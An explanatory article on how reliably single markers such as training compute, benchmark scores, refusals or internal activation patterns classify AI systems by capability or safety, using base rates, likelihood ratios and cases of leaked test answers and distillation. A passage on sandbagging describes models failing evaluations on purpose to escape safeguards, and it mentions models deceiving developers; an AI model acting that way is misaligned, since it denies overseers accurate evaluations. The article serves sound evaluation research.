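# How Reliably a Single Feature Classifies an AI System by Capability or Safety

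## What makes a feature a reliable sign of an AI system's capability or safety?

Nobody can directly observe how capable or safe an AI system is. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network made up of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the network predicts text well. Reading those numbers does not reveal whether the model could help someone break into a power station, or whether it would deceive the company that runs it. Developers and regulators still have to sort models, because some need stronger safeguards than others. They infer capability and safety from features they can observe, such as the amount of computation used in training, an exam score, how often the model refuses harmful requests, or a pattern of activity inside the network.

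A *marker* is the observable feature used in such an inference, and the *target property* is the capability or safety property that people want to learn about. A model can show the marker without having the property, for example if it does very well on a chemistry exam because its training text contained the answers. It can also have the property without showing the marker. Finding out how often each happens requires counting cases. Doctors and psychologists worked out the arithmetic long ago, and it applies unchanged to neural networks, though the counts are harder to get.

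### Capabilities and safety properties

A capability is something a system can do, while a safety property concerns what it tends to do and under what conditions. The same model may be able to write a working computer virus but strongly tend to refuse when asked for one. Knowing that it can write the virus is not enough to predict whether it will refuse, and a model that refuses direct requests might still comply when a user presents the request as part of a story.

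Capability and safety claims need different evidence. One success is enough to establish a capability if luck, leaked answers and human help can't explain it. Even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since a better prompt or better tools might have produced a success. Roughly the reverse holds for safety. One clear violation refutes the claim that a model never does something, but a hundred good answers don't prove it, because the model might behave differently in untested conditions. Refusals are especially easy to misread. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it has shown a tendency to refuse, but the refusal doesn't show whether it knows how.

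Capability and safety usually come in degrees, so sorting systems into classes requires a cutoff, such as "completes at least half of these tasks" or "complies with fewer than one harmful request in a thousand". Evaluators have to choose the cutoff and decide what they are counting before they can measure how well a marker performs. Some detectors sort whole systems, and others sort single answers from one system. The same formulas apply to both, but a performance figure for answers can't be used as a figure for systems.

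### From the marker to the property

A marker's *sensitivity* is the share of systems with the target property that show the marker. Its *false positive rate* is the share of systems without the property that show the marker. Researchers estimate both by checking for the marker in systems that they already know have or lack the property.

Someone assessing a new system starts from the marker instead and wants to know whether the system has the property. For that they need a third number, the *base rate*, which is the share of systems that have the property, whether or not they show the marker. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the textbook example of breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women who come for routine screening have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Only about 7.8% of the women with a positive mammogram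 have cancer, because women without cancer outnumber those with it 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one system with the property for every nine without. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, and the rule is then a single multiplication:

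posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds once the marker has been observed. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability. The rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The share of all systems that have both the property and the marker is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share that have the marker but not the property is one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. The posterior odds are the first share divided by the second. A marker with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative, however often it appears in dangerous systems, because it appears equally often in harmless ones.

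Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, applies one diagnostic test in two hypothetical clinics. The test has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical marker for some dangerous property in AI systems is far better than most real ones, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, which give a likelihood ratio of 95. Someone applies it to 100,000 systems, first where one in ten has the property and then where one in a thousand does.

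| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the property | 10,000 | 100 |
| True cases that the marker flags | 9,500 | 95 |
| Systems without the property | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 900 | 999 |
| Share of flagged systems that have the property | 91% | 9% |
| Correct classifications with the marker | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Correct classifications if every system counts as negative | 90.0% | 99.9% |

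The marker is the same in both columns, but about nine in ten of the systems it flags are dangerous in the first column, compared with about one in eleven in the second.

The last two rows also illustrate a point from Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), a paper on the tests psychologists used to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen pointed out that experience alone often allows accurate guesses, so a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates would. Nobody could check this for most published tests, and the first reason they gave was that "base rates are virtually never reported." The marker fails this standard in the right-hand column, where declaring every system harmless gets 99.9% of the classifications right and using an excellent marker gets 99.0%.

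When fewer than half of systems have a property, the lazy rule is to predict that none do. Using a marker instead turns some misses into hits (base rate × sensitivity) but adds some false alarms ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate). The marker classifies more systems correctly only if the first quantity is larger, which happens when the prior odds exceed one divided by the likelihood ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 95, the base rate must be above 1 in 96. *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) writes out the algebra that Meehl and Rosen only hint at. This comparison treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are for a dangerous AI system. If a miss is a thousand times worse, a marker that classifies fewer systems correctly than the lazy rule can still be well worth using, and relying on the lazy rule would be reckless.

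Even people who use tests professionally can mistake a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to do this. Knowing that most patients with a disorder show the sign, they concluded that most patients with the sign had the disorder. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues told students and physicians at Harvard Medical School that a disease affects one person in a thousand and that a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result is ill. Almost half answered 95%. Only 11 participants gave the correct answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every true case.

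For many safety properties of AI systems, no count exists from which to take a base rate. The share of advanced models that would deceive their developers if they could get away with it is hard to estimate, because there are few advanced models, they resemble one another, and a tendency to deceive is hard to observe. Any base rate is therefore a judgement, and people who disagree about it will interpret the same positive result differently. They can still use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and wants to be 90% sure before acting needs a likelihood ratio of about 9,000. Even a marker that catches every true case would then have to give false positives in no more than about 1 in 9,000 harmless systems.

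### Ruling in and ruling out

The absence of a marker is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of systems with the property that lack the marker, divided by the share of systems without the property that lack it. For the hypothetical marker, this is 5% over 99%, or about one twentieth, so the marker's absence divides the odds that a system has the property by about 20. At a base rate of 10%, a system without the marker has about a 0.6% chance of having the property.

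Few markers are this informative both when present and when absent. A sign rules a property *in* if it almost never occurs without that property, even if it misses most cases. If a marker has a sensitivity of only 20% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, its presence multiplies the odds of the property by 200, while its absence lowers them by only about a fifth. Breaking into a secured test network unaided would be such a sign of hacking ability, though many capable models might never do it during an evaluation.

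A feature can rule a property out if almost every system with the property has the feature, because a system without the feature then almost certainly lacks the property. Suppose 99.9% of systems with some dangerous skill can write working code, as can 40% of systems without that skill. Finding that a model can't write code divides the odds that it has the skill by 600, while finding that it can multiplies those odds by only 2.5.

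Real tests show the same lopsidedness. Vrieze reproduces figures for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Psychologists use the scale to spot people who exaggerate their symptoms. With a cutoff of 90 points, the scale had a sensitivity of 100%, so a lower score ruled out exaggeration in that sample. But it also flagged about a third of the honest patients. Where 16% of patients were exaggerating, only 38% of those above the cutoff were exaggerating, and the scale classified 74% of patients correctly, compared with 84% for calling everybody honest. Where 45% were exaggerating, the same cutoff classified 82% correctly, compared with 55% for calling everybody honest. Raising the cutoff to 100 reduced the false alarms, which made the scale just as accurate as calling everybody honest in the group with the lower rate of exaggeration.

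So "how accurate is this marker?" is a bad question until somebody says which way they mean to use it.

### AUROC and balanced accuracy

Research papers on AI detectors seldom report likelihood ratios. They mostly report one of two summary figures, which are easy to overinterpret.

*AUROC* suits detectors that produce a graded score, such as a number for how deceptive an answer looks. To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to pick a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

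*Balanced accuracy* measures how well a detector classifies cases once the cutoff is set. It is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the detector classifies correctly. Random guessing also gives 0.5. Averaging the two shares prevents a detector from scoring high by calling every case negative when most cases are negative.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are calculated from the positive and negative cases separately, so neither depends on how many there are of each. A high value on either therefore doesn't mean that most flags are correct. The hypothetical marker in the table has a balanced accuracy of 97% in both columns, but 91% of its flags are correct in the first and 9% in the second. The same problem can arise with a detector that has an AUROC of 0.99 and whose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. If its users set the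 cutoff so that it flags 1% of negative cases, it catches about 83% of the positive ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 8% of the cases it flags are real positives.

The summary figures also don't show whether a marker is better at ruling a property in or ruling it out. Suppose one marker flags half of the true cases and no harmless systems, while another flags all of the true cases and half of the harmless systems. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.75, since the two measures are equal for a yes-or-no marker. But a flag from the first marker proves that a system is a true case, while a flag from the second only doubles the odds.

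### The shared-feature problem

False positives are often systematic rather than random, because the harmless systems acquired the same feature by another route. Biologists use the term *homoplasy* for cases where separate lineages gain or lose the same trait independently. Birds and mammals, for example, evolved warm-bloodedness separately, so the trait is a poor guide to which animals are closely related. Training can likewise give the same surface feature to models that differ underneath.

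Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological naming, put plants with two stamens into their own class, Diandria, and the result shows the risk of classifying by a single feature. The class made plants easy to look up, because anyone can count stamens, but knowing that a plant belonged to it revealed hardly anything else about the plant, because two stamens had arisen independently in many groups. By contrast, someone who places a newly found plant in the grass family can predict a good deal about its structure and reproduction, because grasses share many traits through common descent.

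If a class of AI systems is defined by one trait, its members all share that trait but may share nothing else. For example, "models above a certain amount of training computation" is a clearly defined class, but that doesn't help determine whether its members have anything dangerous in common.

Classifying by several traits instead of one helps to the extent that the traits don't share a cause of error. Marsupial moles, golden moles and northern moles come from separate lineages, but all three have cone-shaped heads and flattened front claws because they dig. A naturalist who counted the head and the claws as two independent signs of kinship would be counting the same adaptation twice. Similarly, extra tests of an AI system add less evidence when they share a cause of error.

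### What a test measures

Every formula above assumes that somebody can say which systems truly have the property. A biopsy may settle whether a patient has a disease, but there is no equivalent for "reasoning ability" or "honesty". Psychologists met the same obstacle with intelligence and personality. They use the term *construct validity*, found in the title of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 *Psychological Bulletin* paper "Construct validity in psychological tests" (listed in *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl*), for the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. They assess it partly by checking how well the results of different tests agree. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other, differently built tests of the same property. It has *discriminant validity* if its results do not simply follow a property it was not meant to measure.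 An honesty test would lack discriminant validity if better-informed models always scored higher on it.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply this tradition to benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to score and rank AI models. They argue that a score by itself supports only a conclusion about how well the model would do on more questions from the same source, and only if the test data stayed out of training. Each wider conclusion needs further assumptions. Extrapolating to other benchmarks requires assuming that performance holds up when the data and the scoring method change. Drawing a conclusion about the ability itself also requires assuming that the test captures what the ability consists of. They compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, an image from the test theorist Michael Kane, because one failed step can invalidate the inference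 even if the others hold.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories that drove much of the progress in computer vision. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Other replacement datasets also produced large drops in scores and a stable ranking. ImageNet's scoring rule is also odd, because a model may offer five labels per picture and only one has to match. The answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore counts as fully correct for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is decent evidence about which of two models is better at classifying images, but much weaker evidence about how often either will be wrong elsewhere.

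The ImageNet result is a problem for anyone who wants to use a score as a marker. Classifying systems normally means fixing a cutoff, say 80% correct, and treating every system above it alike. A cutoff depends on the absolute score, which is the part of the result that did not carry over to a new set of photographs.

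## Why do systems with different properties show the same feature?

A marker misleads when something other than the target property can produce it, as leaked answers can produce a pass in a chemistry exam. The false positive rate is a total over all such causes:

false positive rate = the sum, over every other cause, of (how common the cause is among systems without the property × how often it produces the marker)

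Systems that lack a property can still show the feature used to detect it for several reasons, and each cause adds to the false positive rate. For example, if the feature is passing an exam, and 2% of the systems that lack the property trained on leaked answers and half of those pass, leaked answers add one percentage point. The sum of these contributions is exact when no system has two causes at once. Otherwise, it counts some systems twice and is too high.

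Suppose a model can pass the exam only by knowing chemistry or by having seen leaked answers, and that 90% of the models that know chemistry pass, compared with 1% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 90. Later, developers begin to train cheap models on the outputs of better ones, until a fifth of the models that don't know chemistry can imitate one that does, and 40% of these imitators pass. That adds eight percentage points to the false positive rate, which rises from 1% to 9%. The exam hasn't changed, and models that know chemistry pass as often as before, but the likelihood ratio falls to 10. If one model in five knows chemistry, the chance that a passing model knows it falls from 96% to 71%.

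So a likelihood ratio can go out of date even if the test stays the same. The formula also suggests that a marker can be repaired by making the other cause rarer, for example by filtering exam answers out of the training text, or by preventing that cause from producing the feature, for example by writing new questions. The same formula applies to safety markers, where one of the other causes is often capability.

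### Routes to a high score

Language models learn from web text, which contains many of the tests that people give them. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a developer's published assessment of a new model), Anthropic describes how it tries to keep test answers out of the training data. It removes documents that contain five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, documents that share long runs of text with a test, and documents that contain a "canary", a unique string that test makers insert so that developers can find and exclude their material.

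Some answers still got into the training text. One question from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated the probability as 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237, the correct answer, so a grader who checks only the final number would mark it correct. An addition error is unlikely to produce the right answer by chance. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training text.

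Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME and warns that leaked material may have inflated it. The size of any inflation can't be determined from the score, since a model that has memorised an answer might also have been able to work it out.

A model with web access can also find answers during the test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require a model to find specific facts online. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6, running as a team of agents, because an improved cheating detector had flagged 11 unintended solutions that the old one had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The model got 8 of them right, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

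Even if the model had failed all 11 flagged questions, the correction would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point. A shortcut must work on many questions to lift a weak model over a cutoff, and the leaks that Anthropic caught affected fewer than 1% of the questions, so they don't explain the high score. The model got 8 of the 11 right again, which also suggests that a model can take a shortcut it doesn't need. When Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model got only 5 of its 11 flagged questions right again, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Eleven questions are too few to conclude that the weaker model depended more on leaks. Leaks that both detectors missed are a bigger source of uncertainty, because the first detector had already missed the leaks behind these flagged questions.

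Imitation is harder to judge, because a model may learn how another model writes without learning what makes the writing useful. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is much cheaper than developing the same skill from scratch. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distillation on the long written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tends to write more on problems that take people longer, with a correlation of 0.64 between the length of its reasoning and human response times. Six students trained on its reasoning wrote about as much as it did overall, but their correlation was only 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the corresponding models without the distillation.

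The students had copied the length of the teacher's reasoning but lost some of the ability to put effort where it was needed. Judging them by the length of their reasoning would therefore have overstated how well they used effort. They did still learn from the teacher, averaging 90.0% accuracy against 85.7% for the undistilled models. The evidence is thin because all six students had the same teacher and the gap between teacher and students is only just statistically significant.

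In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) found a clearer mismatch between a model's reasoning style and its skill. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the products of 5,000 chemical reactions. It wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every chain of reasoning and got 1.2% of the products right. They then trained it on reasoning by Kimi K3, a stronger model that rarely uses such phrases. The trained model used them in 13% of cases and got 31.0% right. Anyone who treated these phrases as a sign of careful chemistry would have ranked the less accurate version higher. When the team told the trained model to consider alternatives, it reconsidered about 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

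Here the student did learn the teacher's skill, and a stronger student surpassed the teacher. Learning by imitation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a model's score when the questions are new and the grader checks the answers, but a better reason to distrust markers of style, such as length or visible self-correction. A score that reflects real skill can still overstate how firmly a model holds its answers. Further training on its own correct outputs raised the student's score to 42.8%, but also made it easier to talk out of a right answer. Telling it that it was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points before the extra training and by 9.2 points afterward.

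### Routes to a low score

A low score often serves as a marker of *inability*, for instance when a developer argues that a model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The false positives are then capable models that score badly, and the sum covers every reason for failing other than inability.

Safeguards can also lower a capable model's benchmark score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate programs that screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5 and were either refused or sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, depending on how the tester had connected. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,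 it got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the refusals mainly to biology and cybersecurity questions, and they lower a score more when a test contains more of those questions. Vals AI (2026) made the same comparison for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeated it in September. Terminal-Bench measures command-line work, MMLU Pro is a broad academic exam, and the Vals Index combines several tests of economically useful work.

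| Model | Test | Older model fills in | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.64% | 81.27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | MMLU Pro | 91.59% | 91.58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Neither GPQA figure measures what Fable 5 knows about science, because the lower one counts unanswered questions as wrong and the higher one includes almost 38 points from Opus 4.8's answers. The lower figure accurately describes what a customer gets without the fallback, so it is a good marker of usefulness to that customer. But someone who worries that a thief might copy the model and strip off its safeguards needs to know about the underlying model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dealt with this by also testing "helpful-only" versions, from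 which it had removed the harmlessness training and other safeguards, but outside testers usually have no such version.

Poor tools can also hide ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on FigQA, a test about figures in biology papers, and 78.3% once it could crop the images. Human experts score 77%, so the cropping tool moved the model's score from far below theirs to slightly above it. The software that connects a model to its task affects the score too. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and got 57.5% with a standard set-up and 64.7% with OpenAI's own.

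Sometimes models with different capabilities get nearly the same score because the test is flawed. In one part of τ²-bench, a model plays an airline's customer service agent and is marked down if it doesn't refuse requests to change the cheapest tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks for finding legitimate ways around this rule, such as cancelling the booking and making a new one. It scored 70.1% on the original test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected this and other errors in the test, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

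A system can also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer might want this because a model that looks weak needs fewer safeguards. A model might also do it on its own if training has left it with a goal that a bad safety review would threaten. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest one. The formula requires the share of capable models that would underperform and how often they would go undetected, but nobody has either number. The share may depend on whether the models recognise the test. A low score is therefore evidence of inability only to the extent that the tester has reason to believe the system was trying.

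All of these causes make a system look weaker than it is. This is why Anthropic tests several versions of a model for dangerous capabilities and counts the best score among them. Using the best score reduces the risk of underestimating the model, but makes the result more likely to be inflated by leaks or luck.

### Shared descent and separate origin

Two systems may show the same feature because they inherited it from a common source. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional guardrails. If one contains information about how a virus replicates, the other almost certainly does too, because that information is stored in the model they share. A refusal by one is much weaker evidence about the other, because their guardrails differ. Inferring from one product to another is safer when they share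 a base model, as long as the property comes from that model and later training hasn't changed it.

Inheritance from a shared base model also makes it harder to measure how reliably a marker indicates a property. Suppose ten products built on one base model all show the marker and all have the property. Together they may provide little more evidence than one product would, because if the marker and the property occurred together in the base model by coincidence, they would occur together in all ten.

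Related models often repeat each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. For two closely related Llama models from Meta, the figure was 97%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more. Shared descent can also raise a model's score when a related model grades it, because a grader that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct. The graders in the study inflated the scores of weaker models, especially models from the same company or family.

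Outsiders often can't tell which AI models are related. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the objection that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect its outputs, train a model and release it. Statistical tests can settle some of these cases. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models, and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. This comparison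 requires both models' weights, and Anthropic keeps those of Fable 5 private.

A student model can also inherit a trait that no reader would notice in its training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it write only sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes showed a fondness for cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student, sometimes more than the original one, so a tester who looks only for the teacher's trait may miss the effect. How widely the effect occurs is disputed, and the first paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a method of retraining a model with little compute by adjusting a small add-on to it.

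Models from different companies can still behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when company and design differ. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts and measured how similar the answers were. For 21 of the models, the closest match came from the same family, but the families grew more alike with later release dates. The study doesn't establish why.

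Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than the company name. They ran the answers of 38 models through a file compressor. Texts with common patterns compress better together than apart, so the space saved measures how similar two models' answers are beyond their meaning. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted this agreement. Even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

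If unrelated systems share both a marker and a property, that is stronger evidence of a real link than the same pattern in related systems, because inheritance can't explain it. But unrelated systems may also share the marker without the property. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Convergent Evolution*. A language model stores each number from 0 to 999 as a long list of values, and parts of these lists vary in a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that a model had learned some arithmetic structure, such as which numbers share a last digit.

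Fu and colleagues trained models of different designs on identical text and checked whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from the stored values. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most chatbots. It did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older design, although the LSTM had the stronger rhythm. The rhythm came from how often each number occurs in ordinary text, which already follows the same pattern. When the team replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the rhythm survived and the classifier fell to chance. They also proved that without the rhythm, no classifier of this simple kind can beat guessing, but even a very strong rhythm doesn't guarantee success.

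Some markers appear before a system has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used one measure of how similarly different models represent the same inputs. Networks with random, untrained values scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so a large part of the similarity comes from the shared design. Some researchers had taken high similarity as a sign that models were converging on a common picture of the world. An untrained network is an easy control for any internal marker of something models are supposed to learn, because a marker that appears there can't have come from learning.

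## Can a figure from training identify the most capable systems?

Training compute and pretraining loss are both known before a model is tested. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training. Neither changes if the finished model refuses questions or fails them on purpose, and leaked test answers hardly affect them, so they avoid most of the problems that distort test scores. Several laws already use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss.

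### What training compute counts

A language model's training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that this takes. Researchers call them floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common estimate for pretraining is:

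training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes. For each token in the training text, training uses about two operations per parameter to predict the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Several laws set their cutoff at 10²⁶ operations, about eight times as many.

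The total depends on which computation is counted. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning. Even a figure for the whole training run leaves out failed experiments, any computation other models used to write training text, and the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question.

Compute became a guide to capability because pretraining improves predictably with scale. Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* describes these regularities, called *scaling laws*, as observed relationships that predict a model's loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. In a simple form:

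loss = floor + k ÷ computeᵃ

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the floor, k and a from smaller training runs. If a were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor.

As long as most developers trained in similar ways and spent most of their compute on pretraining, the largest run tended to produce the strongest model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were all about to adopt or revise AI laws, and that these efforts largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs.

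But k and a describe one training method. A developer with a better method gets a different curve and can reach the same loss with less compute. So compute can rank models that share a method, but the ranking can fail when the methods differ.

### Why a smaller run can produce a stronger model

Ranking models by size was already failing in 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks, and that Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro. These cases don't prove that the better model used less compute, since a developer can train a small model on more text. The article also cites an explanation from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing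 it used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's outputs. If that is right, part of Sonnet's capability came from the compute used to train Opus, which a count of Sonnet's own operations would miss.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to move a large model's skills into a smaller one, because this made them much cheaper to sell. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

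Distillation has the same effect when the teacher belongs to another company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of the difference. A developer that trails by a few months can also use efficiency improvements that others have already shown to work, or train on the same practice tasks at lower cost. It needs less compute for the same result because it skips much of the search for a working method.

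Reinforcement learning weakened the link further. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having contributed to the speedup, since it teaches a model to use long reasoning productively, but doesn't prove that it did.

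On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders disclosed how far the link between training compute and capability had weakened at their company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal on loss, states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his earlier work helped establish scaling laws. Sam McCandlish made the same statement that day. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (IT之家), McCandlish said that these included models that had pushed the frontier of capability, that some had used far fewer operations, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

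This matters most for anyone who wants to use compute to rule out capability, because several of the most capable systems of 2026 evidently stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many such systems the cutoff would miss, because neither statement gives figures for individual models. The pattern may be stronger at Anthropic than elsewhere. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. If so, when two models are equally capable, the one from the less efficient developer would reach the cutoff first.

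A very large training run is still decent evidence of capability, because few developers would pay for one without reason to expect a strong model. But it isn't conclusive. Understanding AI cites press reports from 2024 that recent large runs had disappointed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. One of these runs was for an OpenAI model code-named Orion, which improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

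凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest news report on Kaplan's post, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Counting the operations in one run leaves out much of that compute.

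### What pretraining loss measures

Loss measures a result of training, so it captures better methods as well as larger runs. To calculate it, developers take text that the model hasn't seen and record, for each token, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × the sum of log(probability of each actual token)

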